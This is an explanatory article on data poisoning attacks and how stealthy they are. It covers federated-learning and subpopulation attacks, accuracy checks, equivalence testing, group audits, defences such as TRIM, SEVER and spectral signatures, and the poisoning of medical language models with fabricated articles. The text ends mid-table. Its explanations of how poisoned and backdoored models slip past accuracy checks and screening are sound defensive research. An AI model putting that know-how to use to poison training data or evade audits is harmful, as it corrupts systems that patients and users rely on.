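*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter definition of stealth than low collateral damage. It studies an attack on federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. The attacker controls some participants and wants the combined model to give one chosen wrong label to every image in a source class, such as one kind of defect. Under the definition, the poisoned model must give every image outside that class exactly the same label as the clean model does.

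In the table's terms, this criterion requires zero prediction disagreement outside the target group. It is so strict that a second model trained on clean data would usually fail it. It still allows changes in robustness and in distance to the decision boundary, as long as no predicted label changes.

Liu and colleagues report overall accuracy, attack success rate and a parameter similarity score, but not how often the clean and poisoned models agree on individual images. Across three industrial datasets, the average attack success rate was 83.97%, and the poisoned models' average accuracy was 85.13%, about 8.9 points below that of the clean models. Overall accuracy includes the source class, so this drop alone doesn't show how much accuracy fell on the other classes.

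A rough calculation for one dataset, photographs of material textures, suggests that the attack also caused errors outside the source class. The clean model's accuracy was 99.2% on 560 test images. When the attack succeeded on 80% of the source class, accuracy was close to 90%, which means about 50 more errors. The paper's data summary lists six classes, but the number of images matches the full collection of 28 materials with 160 images each, which gives about 20 test images per class. With six equal classes, the source class alone would account for about 75 errors, more than the total. Even if the poisoned model misclassified all 20 source images, about 30 new errors fell on other materials, or nearly 6% of the images outside the source class.

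The attack therefore didn't meet its own definition on this dataset. Retraining noise can't explain the gap, because two clean models that are each wrong on 0.8% of images can disagree on at most 1.6%.

The similarity score doesn't show that the decision boundary is unchanged either. Liu and colleagues calculated it by reducing the parameters of each participant's model to two numbers and measuring the distance between the average honest model and the average malicious one. On photographs of power-line equipment, the distance was about a sixth of that for three older attacks. The score compares the models that participants send to the server, not the combined model with a clean one, and it doesn't involve any predictions. Liu and colleagues had already trained clean models to obtain their baseline accuracies, so they could have tested the definition directly by counting the test images outside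 the source class that the clean and poisoned models labeled differently.

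## How small must the loss be to pass an ordinary accuracy check?

Measuring collateral damage requires comparing a poisoned model with an otherwise identical clean one, which a developer under attack doesn't have. The developer has only the poisoned model, its score on some test data, and an idea of what the score should be, which may come from a contract or earlier versions of the model. The more precise that idea is, the smaller the accuracy loss must be to go unnoticed.

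An accuracy score in a contract is usually a minimum. If the minimum is 85% and a clean model would have scored 90%, an attack can lower the score by five points and the customer will still accept the model. Comparing the model with earlier versions can expose a smaller loss, as long as the developer scores them on the same test inputs and the earlier versions were trained on clean data. If last year's version was trained on the same poisoned records, the two scores will probably agree and the loss will go undetected.

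### How much accuracy varies without an attack

A drop in accuracy stands out only if it is larger than the usual variation between retraining runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares checking that variation to measuring one object twice to learn how precise a ruler is.

Suppose a developer's scores from many clean runs follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. If the developer investigates every model that scores more than 1.64s below the average, 5% of clean models will cause a false alarm. An attack that lowers average accuracy by s will pass this check about 74% of the time. One that lowers it by 1.64s will pass half the time, and one that lowers it by 3.3s only 5% of the time.

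The size of s varies widely between tasks. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) calculated s for two public collections of trained models: 1,000 copies of a small CIFAR-10 network and 25 copies of the language model BERT, adapted to several tasks. The ImageNet figure in the table is Picard's, as reported in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*.

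| Task | Standard deviation (s) | Loss at the alarm threshold (1.64s) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.1 points | 0.16 points |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 0.49 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 1.36 | 2.2 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 6.1 | 10 |

Jagielski and colleagues measured a loss of 1.4 points outside the target group on their small CIFAR-10 network. A loss of that size would exceed the threshold on the first three tasks but fall well below it on RTE. The thresholds for MNLI and RTE differ by a factor of almost 30, even though the two are nearly the same task for the same language model.

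The bell curve is only an approximation. A minority of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks trained badly, and the worst scored 8 points below the median. A developer with that many runs should count the clean scores below a proposed threshold instead of relying on the formula.

Most developers have far fewer runs. To keep false alarms at 5%, the threshold has to be about 2.3 times the measured standard deviation with five clean runs, and about 3.4 times with three. Three runs also give a very poor estimate of s. If the measured value is 0.3 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.9 points. With a single earlier version, the developer can't estimate s and has to get a value from another source.

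Borrowing is risky because s depends on the training procedure. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports an experiment with 500 seeds in which accuracy varied much less when the researchers fine-tuned an existing network than when they trained one from scratch.

Papers on poisoning seldom set such a threshold. Gupta and colleagues define the attacker's goal as lowering accuracy on the group without affecting predictions outside it, which allows no loss if taken literally. Jagielski and colleagues write that a good filter function guarantees low collateral damage, but they don't give a number for "low" there. Readers have to decide whether 0.3 or 2.9 points is small, and the answer depends on s, which the 2021 paper doesn't report.

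### The most that one ruined group can cost

An attacker can keep the fall in overall accuracy small by choosing a small group. Overall accuracy falls by γT + (1 − γ)C, where γ is the group's share of the data, T the target damage and C the collateral damage. If C is zero, the fall is γT, which is at most γ because T can't exceed 100%. The limit is lower if the clean model already made mistakes on the group, because T can't exceed the clean model's accuracy there. For example, if the group makes up 3% of the data and the clean model was right about 60% of it, the attack can lower overall accuracy by at most 1.8 points.

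This bound depends on C being zero or negative. In the 2021 attacks on the small CIFAR-10 network, the target clusters made up about 0.5% of the data, so the bound would be half a point. But target damage was 32.7% and collateral damage was 1.4%, so overall accuracy fell by about 1.5 points, three times the bound. For the large face classifier, overall accuracy fell by about 3.1 points, nearly six times the bound. In both cases, an attacker who relied only on the group's small size would have badly underestimated the risk of discovery.

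How much a group's errors can lower overall accuracy depends on the group's share of the test data, not the training data. Trucks might be 3% of the training data but a sixth of a test set with equal numbers of six kinds of vehicle. Misclassifying every truck could then lower accuracy by almost 17 percentage points.

### Ninety-six per cent of trucks and no change in accuracy

Harrison Dahme's preprint *Poisoned Acoustics* makes the stronger claim that the bound holds for any architecture and any attack method. This is wrong in general because the derivation includes only errors on the targeted class. An attack that also caused errors on cars could lower overall accuracy by far more than trucks' share of the data.

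After the attack on 48 labels, the network classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, yet overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks make up about 2.7% of the 9,600 recordings. If the clean network had recognised every truck, the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, unless performance on other vehicles improved.

The clean network may have recognised hardly any trucks, but then it must have mistaken most of them for buses, trams or something else, because according to the preprint it called almost none of them cars. This seems odd for a network trained on data in which 84.4% of the recordings are cars. A program that always answered "car" would score 84.4%, only 3.2 points less than the clean network.

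Alternatively, the poison may have improved accuracy on cars. If the clean network misclassified some cars as trucks, training on 48 trucks labelled "car" might stop those errors. Because there are so many cars, a gain of about 3 percentage points in accuracy on them would offset misclassifying nearly all the trucks. Collateral damage would then be negative, at roughly −2.7%, and the overall score would stay steady despite two large changes in opposite directions.

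Chance is a less likely explanation. Dahme writes that a fall of 2.9 points is smaller than the variation between training runs, but does not report how large that variation is. The test set probably had about 1,440 recordings, including 39 trucks, because a reported rate of 94.87% matches 37 out of 39. For a test set of that size, Jordan's approximation, which is only rough for six classes, gives a standard deviation of about 0.66 points for a single run. The poisoned score is an average over three seeds. Even if the clean score came from a single run, chance would have to hide an expected fall of 2.6 points, which is more than three standard deviations of the difference between the two scores. A network that trains less reliably than the approximation assumes could still vary that much.

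The other attack strengths make the result harder to interpret.

| Labels changed | Share of the roughly 182 training trucks | Trucks called cars | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | About 0% | 87.6% |
| 48 | 26% | 95.7% | 87.6% |
| 96 | 53% | 94.9% | 87.4% |
| 192 | 105% | 95.7% | 86.4% |

The last row can't be right as described, because the attack relabels only trucks and there were fewer than 192 of them. Since 192 is 2% of all 9,600 recordings, the percentages seem to refer to the whole dataset, not just the training portion. The 48 changed labels would then be about 0.7% of the training labels instead of the reported 0.5%.

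If the last attack relabelled every training truck, the network had no examples labelled "truck" and could hardly have learned to use the label. If accuracy on the other classes stayed the same, the fall of 1.2 points would mean that the clean network recognised about 44% of trucks, but the unchanged accuracy in the second row would mean that it recognised almost none. These results conflict, so accuracy on other classes must have changed, or chance must explain part of the difference.

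Surprisingly, relabelling a quarter of the trucks did as much harm as relabelling half or all of them. The attack may already have reached its full effect at a quarter, but a network that called most trucks cars without any poison would produce the same flat pattern. The only evidence against this second explanation is the clean rate of "about 0%", which, unlike the three poisoned rates, has no confidence interval. A table of the clean network's answers for each class would have settled the question.

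The preprint is therefore good evidence that a network can miss nearly every truck and still score 87.6%. It doesn't show how much of that failure the poison caused or that accuracy on the other classes was unchanged.

### Showing that two scores are the same

*Poisoned Acoustics* describes accuracy as statistically indistinguishable from the clean score at every attack strength, including the one where it fell by 1.2 points. This is weak evidence that the scores were the same, because the comparison used only three seeds. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and rejects that assumption only if the evidence is strong enough. With so little data, the test will usually fail to detect a difference even if one exists.

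Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the true difference is at least some margin δ. The researcher chooses δ as the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. They may call the scores equivalent only if they can reject the assumption in both directions, which is why the usual method is called two one-sided tests. Knopov and Shvai show that this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

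Suppose a researcher trains three clean and three poisoned vehicle classifiers, each with the 0.66-point standard deviation estimated above, and finds the same average accuracy for both groups. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −1.15 to 1.15 points, which rules out a fall of 2 points but not a fall of 1 point. Even if the true difference were zero, the researcher would need about nine runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 1 point.

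That number comes from a formula of Knopov and Shvai's. For a 5% error level and an 80% chance of success, the number of runs of each kind is roughly

n = 17 × s² / δ²

with a small upward correction when n is low. They advise at least five runs whatever the formula gives. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs. For a margin of one point, the small CIFAR-10 network needs 33 runs of each kind and RTE needs 636, so nobody is likely to establish that an attack on an RTE model costs less than a point.

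A small experiment can easily fail to show that two methods are equivalent, even when a larger one does. Knopov and Shvai compared two standard training algorithms, Adam and SGD, using ten pairs of small CIFAR-10 networks with matched seeds. The full set of ten pairs showed that the two algorithms' accuracies were within one point of each other. When they repeated the test on every possible subset of three pairs, only 3% of the subsets were enough to show this. Small experiments did much better on MNLI, where s is low. In a comparison of two learning rates (settings for how far each training step changes the model), 67% of the subsets of three pairs were enough, as were 99% of the subsets of five.

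*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) handles a three-seed comparison more carefully. Two versions of an image classifier had average accuracies only 0.03 points apart, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.79 to 1.72 points. The paper concludes that the experiment doesn't establish that the two perform equally well. Another pair of versions differed by 0.10 points but had a much narrower interval, so a small difference between averages doesn't show that the experiment measured that difference precisely.

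The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they can pick one that the data already satisfy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, calculates its margins from the data, but it presents them as limits on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence.

The natural margin for a claim of stealth is one based on the developer's check. An average loss of 1.64s would still expose half of the poisoned models, so the margin should be smaller, perhaps one standard deviation. Setting δ = s in the formula gives about 18 clean and 18 poisoned runs, which is practical for a classifier that trains in minutes but not for a very large model.

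### Scores for each group

The developer can make the check much more sensitive by scoring each class or group separately. If an attack ruins a group, the group's accuracy falls by T, while overall accuracy falls by only γT. If the group's error rate is similar to that of the rest of the data, its score is also noisier by a factor of 1/√γ, because it rests on fewer test points. The ratio of damage to noise is therefore 1/√γ times higher in the group's score than in the overall score. This is a sixfold improvement for a group like the trucks and a tenfold one for a group that makes up 1% of the data.

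Suppose the clean vehicle classifier had recognised 30 of the 39 test trucks and the poisoned one recognised 2. Overall accuracy would fall by 1.9 points, about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two clean runs. Accuracy on trucks would fall by 72 points, about nine times the corresponding standard deviation. A developer could easily dismiss the first drop as bad luck, but not the second. Averaging the six classes' accuracies with equal weight would also expose the attack, because the drop on trucks alone would lower that average by 12 points.

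Dahme lists per-class scores as a check that catches label flipping but misses backdoors. Yet in the preprint's backdoor experiment, the network classified 94.87% of trucks as cars whether or not they carried the trigger, so per-class scores would have caught that attack too. They would miss a backdoor that made the network misclassify only trucks with the trigger.

Groups need their own thresholds because some groups' scores vary much more between clean runs than others' do. In *Robust benchmarking of DeepLabv3 hybrid models for multiclass fundus screening*, a study of eye disease, the detection rate for diabetic retinopathy varied most over five runs, while the rates for healthy eyes and two other diseases were fairly steady. The data splits also changed between those runs, so the seeds alone may not explain the variation.

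Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained the same speech recognition system with six seeds, changing nothing else, and measured the percentage of words each run got wrong. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the best and worst runs differed by 0.04 percentage points. On Black speakers in a different collection, the group the system served worst, the difference was 4.68 points. Some of this contrast is due to the recordings being unfamiliar. But a developer who tested only on familiar recordings would have thought the six systems interchangeable, and might then have blamed an attacker for a four-point change in one group's error rate.

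Even a yes-or-no verdict about a group can change by chance. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), retraining a small network with a new seed changed between 3.4% and 8.0% of its decisions about income, employment, mortgages and diabetes, depending on the dataset. It also reversed 6 of 60 verdicts in a fairness audit.

A class score is also less sensitive when the attacker targets only part of a class. The five worst-hit clusters for the large CIFAR-10 network had about 72 test images each, compared with 1,000 in each class. If all the images in a cluster belonged to one class, target damage of 61.6% would lower that class's accuracy by about 4.4 points and overall accuracy by 0.44. The 4.4-point fall is nearly four times the standard deviation of the difference between two clean runs, so a developer who compared all ten classes would have a fair chance of noticing it. For a group half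 that size, the fall would be about 2.2 points, and chance differences among ten classes could easily hide it.

Scores for smaller groups would be more sensitive, but the developer has to decide which groups to score. A vehicle classifier already has a list of vehicle types to use, but a face classifier that predicts gender has only two classes, and both contain people over 60. Unless the developer has recorded ages or has some other reason to score older faces separately, an ordinary report won't show that the model fails on them.

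## Which other checks can find an attack with low collateral damage?

A developer can check more than overall accuracy. An attack may also show in the training data, the model's internal features or weights, its accuracy on particular groups, or complaints from the people the attack harms.

| Where an attack may show | What someone can examine | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples with wrong or unusual labels | The data, and either time to read it or a program to screen it |
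| Internal features or weights | Training examples that the model represents differently from others with the same label | The model and its training data |
| Accuracy on named groups | The error rate for each group | Correctly labelled test data, and a record of who belongs to which group |
| Complaints | Reports of wrong answers | Users who can tell that an answer was wrong |

Low collateral damage means only that an attack has little effect on accuracy outside the target group. A developer might still find the attack by noticing wrong labels in the training data, or through complaints from the target group, such as older people misclassified by a face classifier.

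Conversely, an attack can pass a check of the data but fail a check of accuracy. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five programs that remove unusual points before training. One measures how far a point lies from the centre of its class, and another measures how badly a model fits it. Together, the programs stopped every existing attack tested, but not new attacks whose poisoned points resembled clean data. With 3% poison, the new attacks raised a linear classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% on emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

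Anyone who measured accuracy would have noticed those errors. The attackers also knew the clean training data and the screening procedure, so the study tested a worst case. Still, the results show that poisoned points don't have to look unusual.

### Removing suspicious training examples

A person can recognise the mistake in a photograph of an old man labelled "woman", but only if they see the photograph. If 40 of 7,040 training photographs are poisoned, a random sample of 80 has only about a 37% chance of containing any of them.

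Jagielski and colleagues tested whether existing programs could find the poisoned points in such an attack. TRIM trains a model, discards the training points with the highest loss, and repeats until the set of discarded points stops changing. SEVER scores each point by its gradient, which is the change the point would make to the model's parameters, and discards points that pull the parameters in an unusual direction. The researchers gave both programs the exact number of poisoned points, which a real developer wouldn't know, so these results are close to the best the programs could do.

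The table gives target damage on four clusters of faces in the small classifier, with two poisoned photographs for each clean one (α = 2).

| Cluster | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | −2% | 17% |
| 2 | 31% | 6% | 17% |
| 3 | 29% | 19% | 18% |
| 4 | 24% | 26% | 18% |
| Average | 33% | 12% | 17.5% |

TRIM completely repaired the damage to one cluster but didn't help another, where damage rose from 24% to 26%. That rise is probably a single photograph, since clusters in these experiments had about 40 test images each, so TRIM didn't clearly harm the group. Both programs reduced the average damage considerably, but at α = 1 TRIM lowered it only from 19% to 14%, while SEVER lowered it to 9%. SEVER's results at that rate were also uneven. Damage to one cluster fell from 18% to 2%, but damage to another fell only from 26% to 21%.

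TRIM did worse on film reviews. It didn't reduce target damage at all in the small model, and reduced it by only about 8% in the large one.

Such failures occur partly because a high loss shows only that a label disagrees with the model. Once a model has learned the attacker's labels for a group, the correct labels for that group have a high loss. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial dataset, where TRIM discarded the genuine points in the target group and made the attack more effective.

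### A defence can do more harm than the attack

The same study tested two defences designed to find backdoors in a model's internal features. Activation clustering groups the training examples by these features and discards groups that look suspicious. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the features vary most and discards the examples furthest along it. Jagielski and colleagues tried each on the cluster with the highest target damage.

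| Data and model | Defence | Poison found | Training data removed | Target damage, before → after | Collateral damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, small | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2% → 18.8% | 3.8% |
| Faces, small | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2% → 29.0% | 1.5% |
| Film reviews, large | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6% → 47.7% | 1.3% |
| Film reviews, large | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6% → 51.7% | 0.6% |

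On the face dataset, activation clustering found every poisoned photograph, yet the target group's high error rate hardly fell. It removed about 1,800 images to catch roughly 40 poisoned ones, or about 44 genuine photographs for each poisoned one. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to this loss of training data.

The defended model also made more errors on people outside the group. Its collateral damage of 3.8% is about 230 extra errors on the test photographs, while undefended attacks on this model averaged 0.3%, or about 18. A developer comparing accuracy scores might accept the poisoned model and reject the defended one. Any test of a defence should therefore report collateral damage, measured against a clean model, as well as how much poison the defence finds.

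On the reviews, spectral signatures removed 15% of the training data and 13.3% of the poison, which is no better than discarding reviews at random. On the faces, the method found poison at three times the random rate, but target damage still rose by about seven points, which is only two or three photographs in a group of this size.

### Defences tested in 2025

Jagielski and colleagues published these results in 2021, and some newer defences have the same problem. *Like Oil and Water* tests EPIc, a 2022 defence that repeatedly discards training examples whose gradients are isolated from those of other examples. Rare but genuine examples often have isolated gradients too. In a set of bird photographs where most waterbirds appear over water, EPIc discarded the few waterbirds photographed on land at about the same rate as the poison.

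The harm from the defence was clearest in a test on celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the smallest group was blond men. The lowest accuracy on any group was 40.5% with the normal version of EPIc and 54.8% with a version that was prevented from discarding any photographs of blond men. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 94.0% and 93.9%. The harm the defence did to a small group therefore didn't show up in overall accuracy, just as the harm from a subpopulation attack wouldn't.

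That test used a backdoor attack. The researchers also tried a subpopulation attack on the bird photographs, poisoning 2% of the training data. With EPIc, accuracy on the target group was almost the same as in an unpoisoned model. EPIc did little to produce this result, because the attack lowered the group's accuracy by less than 1% in a test without EPIc.

In that other test, the researchers trained the model with Just Train Twice, a method meant to help small groups. It trains a preliminary model, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and gives them extra weight in a second round. When the researchers blocked the extra weight for poisoned examples, the attack had almost no effect. When they let the method run normally, it gave extra weight to 98.2% of the poison and 94.6% of the waterbirds on land. Accuracy on the target group then fell by 31.4%, and overall accuracy was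 66.0% instead of 90.8%.

Both methods treat an example as special if the model finds it hard to learn. Rare and mislabelled examples are both hard to learn because few other examples support them. *Like Oil and Water* proves that, under certain assumptions, poison made by relabelling the model's easiest group will usually have a higher loss than any genuine group. A program that discards examples in order of loss, highest first, would then remove the poison before the rare examples, but it couldn't tell where the poison ends and the rare examples begin.

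Another approach is to prevent the model from distinguishing the target group. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) describes a program that removes demographic information from the features of CT scans before a model uses them to predict lung cancer. The researchers flipped up to 100% of the labels for one sex and measured the gap between the model's error rates for men and women on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap came close to 1 with the original features when men were the target, but it never exceeded 0.046 with the altered features.

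This is a large improvement in fairness, but a small gap doesn't prove that the poison did little harm. If a model can't distinguish men's scans from women's, wrong labels on men's scans can affect predictions for both. If both sexes received equally bad predictions, the gap would stay small, but the defence would have turned target damage into collateral damage. Comparing the error rates for each sex with those of a clean model would show whether this happened.

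### Auditing named groups

Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a diverse, carefully annotated validation set might get around their impossibility theorem by letting people measure accuracy on each group. Collecting and annotating that data takes considerable work, and whoever does it has to know in advance which groups an attacker might choose.

An audit can be very effective where those groups are known. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays after changing labels from "pneumonia" to "no finding" for patients of one sex, one age band or a combination of the two. The share of pneumonia cases that the model missed rose in the targeted groups. They call such attacks undetectable because overall performance doesn't reveal them, but a table of miss rates by age and sex would expose most of them.

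However, the table might not identify the right target. For each group, Kulkarni and colleagues calculated how quickly the gap between its miss rate and the overall miss rate grew as they changed more labels. A higher score means the gap grew faster.

| Target of the attack | Score for the target | Another affected group | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients aged 60–80 | 2.54 | Patients aged 40–60 | 1.74 |
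| Male patients under 20 | 3.16 | Female patients under 20 | 2.45 |
| Female patients under 20 | −0.18 | Male patients under 20 | 1.99 |

In the last row, the attack on girls and young women mainly harmed boys and young men. An auditor would rightly conclude that the model failed young male patients, but might then look for wrong labels in their records instead of those of girls and young women.

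These scores compare each group with the overall average, so they don't measure collateral damage. When the researchers targeted women, the score was 3.91 for women and −3.91 for men. With only two groups, if one is above the average the other must be below it, so men's negative score doesn't rule out a rise in their miss rate too.

An audit can also miss an attack because of who is in the test data. The score for patients under 20 was 3.85 on the original collection of X-rays but −0.87 and −0.08 on two outside collections, which contained no children. Kulkarni and colleagues left patients over 80 out of their main results because there were too few to analyse. They also poisoned the validation set, so a developer who audited the model on those labels would have counted many missed cases of pneumonia as correct answers.

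Recent audits handle small samples more carefully. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) compares how often chest X-ray models call ill patients healthy in each group with the rate in the largest group. It repeats the calculation on 500 random resamplings of the patients to estimate the uncertainty of each gap. But in one collection, the researchers excluded patients whose race was "Unknown" or "Other" from their analysis of how well the models' features reveal race. An audit of the face classifier with the same exclusion would have missed the group that was easiest to attack, because the face dataset puts Latino and Middle Eastern people under "Other".

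*Adversarial Bias* (2025) presents another attack that harms fairness while preserving overall performance, and recommends that developers actively monitor fairness measures. Many models serve some groups badly without any attack, so a sudden change in one group's error rate is better evidence of poisoning than a rate that was high from the start. This makes monitoring over time more informative than a single audit.

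### Searching for groups nobody has named

Developers can also search automatically for groups that a model serves badly, which researchers call slice discovery. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the goal as finding a group S that satisfies

average loss on S > average loss on all inputs + ε

where ε is a margin the developer chooses. The members of S should also resemble each other, so that a person can see what they have in common. The search needs labelled data that the model didn't train on, because a deep network often fits its training data almost perfectly. Poison makes this requirement even more important. A model that has learned wrong labels for older faces will appear to be right on the poisoned photographs.

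Early searches relied on recorded attributes, according to *BehaviorBox* (2025), while later ones such as GEORGE, Spotlight and Domino look for clusters of errors in a model's learned features. The later approach suits images because structured records of their attributes are still hard to obtain, as *VISLIX* (2025) notes. Jagielski and colleagues chose their targets in much the same way, so a developer who clusters test images by their features has a reasonable chance of forming a group that overlaps the attacker's.

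Such searches may find failures that a demographic audit would miss. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) suggests that model performance often differs only slightly by age and sex because they aren't the main causes of a model's errors. The researchers test these searches by adding artificial marks to medical images to create groups with known members. A poisoned group could also be used to test a search, since the researcher who plants the poison knows which inputs it targets.

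A search that sorts test images into large groups may miss a small poisoned cluster. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares several search methods, most of them set to find between 2 and 20 groups. If a search divided 10,000 test images into 20 equal groups, each would contain 500. If one group included a whole poisoned cluster of 50 images, on which the model had lost half its accuracy, the group's error rate would rise by only five points, which is easy to mistake for a natural difference between groups. Methods that use the model's errors to form the groups should do better. *CASPER* (2026) describes Domino as one such method.

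Searching through more and smaller groups also produces more candidates to check. *CASPER* points out that an exhaustive search can return a very large number of them, so one tool, SliceTeller, removes redundant ones. Even without duplicates, a long list will include some groups that look bad by chance.

A short list is still valuable because people can use it to decide which training data to inspect. At α = 1, poisoned examples make up less than 1% of the face dataset but half of the target cluster. Someone who checked 80 photographs from that cluster would find about 40 wrong labels, while a random 80 from the whole dataset would probably contain none. Neither the search nor the inspection proves an attack by itself, but together they could reveal one that doesn't show up in accuracy outside the target cluster.

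This works less well if ordinary labels are unreliable. Kulkarni and colleagues note that wrong labels are common in medical images because doctors disagree and automatic labelling tools make mistakes. A reader who finds many errors in one group might blame the labelling tool rather than an attack.

### Complaints from those harmed

People can complain only if they know that an answer is wrong. If a photo app labels someone with the wrong gender, they can see the mistake at once. If a model wrongly classifies a patient as healthy, the patient may not find out for weeks, and may never learn that a model was involved. A person refused a loan usually can't tell what a clean model would have decided.

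The number of complaints depends mostly on the size of the target group and the target damage. Low collateral damage could make a pattern in the complaints easier to recognise, because nearly all the new ones would come from similar people. But the developer would have to record who complained and about what, and a small group might produce only a few complaints.

### Attacks on a single input

An attack on a single input doesn't affect a group that defenders could audit. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), argues that such attacks leave no trace at the level of the whole population of inputs. Defenders should therefore identify the most vulnerable inputs beforehand and protect those first.

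The premise holds for accuracy, since one new error in 10,000 test images lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. But Xu and colleagues assert it without testing it, and an attack could still leave traces elsewhere. Their main attacks altered 1% of the training images, which for CIFAR-10 is 500 images that someone could examine.

One way to find vulnerable inputs is to train a model on clean data many times from different random starting points and record, after each pass through the data, whether it classifies a given test image correctly. The image's score is the fraction of correct answers, taken over 100 training runs of 40 passes each for CIFAR-10. Images with low scores should be easier to attack because the model's answers for them are already unstable.

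The researchers then attacked the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each class, running 72,000 attacks in all. For airplanes, attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time on the low-scoring images and 47.28% of the time on the high-scoring ones. The researchers suggest that defenders inspect the most vulnerable inputs by hand, compare the answers of several models, or use defences with a mathematical guarantee.

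The score is less useful away from these extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen airplane images, its correlation with the success rate was only −0.14 for the same attack, though it was −0.51 for another. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, high-scoring images were sometimes easier to attack than low-scoring ones. In one test, the attack succeeded 65.6% of the time on high-scoring images and 25% on low-scoring ones. Xu and colleagues think this happened because the model had too few images of each class to learn stable answers.

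The method also assumes that the defender has clean training data, which a developer who suspects poison may not have. It is also unclear whether the same idea would identify vulnerable groups. In the experiments by Rose, Suya and Evans on linear classifiers, the clean model's accuracy on a group didn't strongly predict how much poison an attack needed. A defender who protected only the groups with many errors could therefore leave an easy target exposed.

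## What counts as collateral damage in a language model?

In a language model, collateral damage is any harm that poisoning does to the model's answers outside the attacker's target. It is harder to measure than in a classifier. A face classifier gives every photograph one of two labels, so a researcher can count the errors separately for test photographs inside and outside the target group. A language model can answer a question in many acceptable ways, and nobody has a complete list of the questions people might ask or the ways an answer might get worse.

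Suppose an attacker wants a model to give false information about vaccines. A question about vaccine side effects is clearly in the target group and a request to translate a menu is outside it, but a question about what to do before a trip to Kenya could be counted either way. The researcher also has to decide what counts as damage. If the poisoned model translates the menu correctly but adds an insult, a score for translation accuracy may not change.

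One way to adapt the earlier formula is to calculate collateral damage separately for each kind of bad behaviour, b, such as giving dangerous advice:

C_b = E[ p_b(poisoned model, x) − p_b(clean model, x) | F(x) = 0 ]

Here x is a prompt, F is the filter function, and p_b is the probability that the model's answer shows behaviour b. The formula uses a probability because language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. C_b is specific to one behaviour, so measuring it for insults doesn't give its value for dangerous advice.

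### Clean performance and two kinds of stealth

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, examined 65 papers and proposed common definitions for them. They replace accuracy on clean data with a broader "clean performance metric":

CPM = (1/n) × Σ s(M(x), y)

M is the poisoned model, and the sum runs over n clean test examples, each with an input x and a reference answer y. The function s scores each answer. In classification, s is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, so the metric is accuracy. For other tasks, researchers have used perplexity (how poorly a model predicts a text), the overlap between a model's summary and a reference summary, and the shift in a model's political bias.

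The formula includes only the poisoned model, so a researcher has to calculate the same score for a clean model and subtract. Fendley and colleagues also allow several metrics for one attack, which suits language models better than a single score. But each metric is an average over a test set, so it can hide severe damage to one topic, as an average over clusters can.

Fendley and colleagues found that researchers use "stealthy" to describe several properties, including preserving performance on clean inputs and using little poison. They define two further kinds of stealth. Input stealthiness is how natural the poisoned text looks to a person or a screening program. Model stealthiness is how well the trained model avoids detection by methods, such as spectral signatures, that examine its behaviour or internal features.

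A model can do well on clean performance and badly on model stealthiness. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in 2025, describes models whose scores on public medical benchmarks barely changed after an attacker fine-tuned them on wrong answers. But their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, had a larger norm, which is a measure of their overall size. A developer with a clean model for comparison could check this without querying either model.

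### Vaccine misinformation and medical exams

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues added false medical articles to language models' training text. They used GPT-3.5 to write the articles in the style of real research papers. A program that checks only for fluent writing would probably accept them, though a doctor might not.

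The smallest attack that had a clear effect targeted vaccines. The researchers, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, report that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words) increased harmful content by 4.8%. The replaced tokens made up 0.001% of the training data, or about 2,000 articles. According to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica report, over 7% of the poisoned model's answers were harmful.

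The 4.8% is almost certainly a rise in percentage points. A relative increase of 4.8% would have raised the rate by only about 0.3 points, and the researchers would have needed tens of thousands of answers to detect that, but they reviewed hundreds by hand. The clean model's rate was therefore probably between 2% and 3%, and the attack roughly tripled it.

Yet the poisoned models matched clean ones on standard benchmarks. Alber and colleagues used these seven:

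| Benchmark | What it tests | Test items |
|---|---|---|
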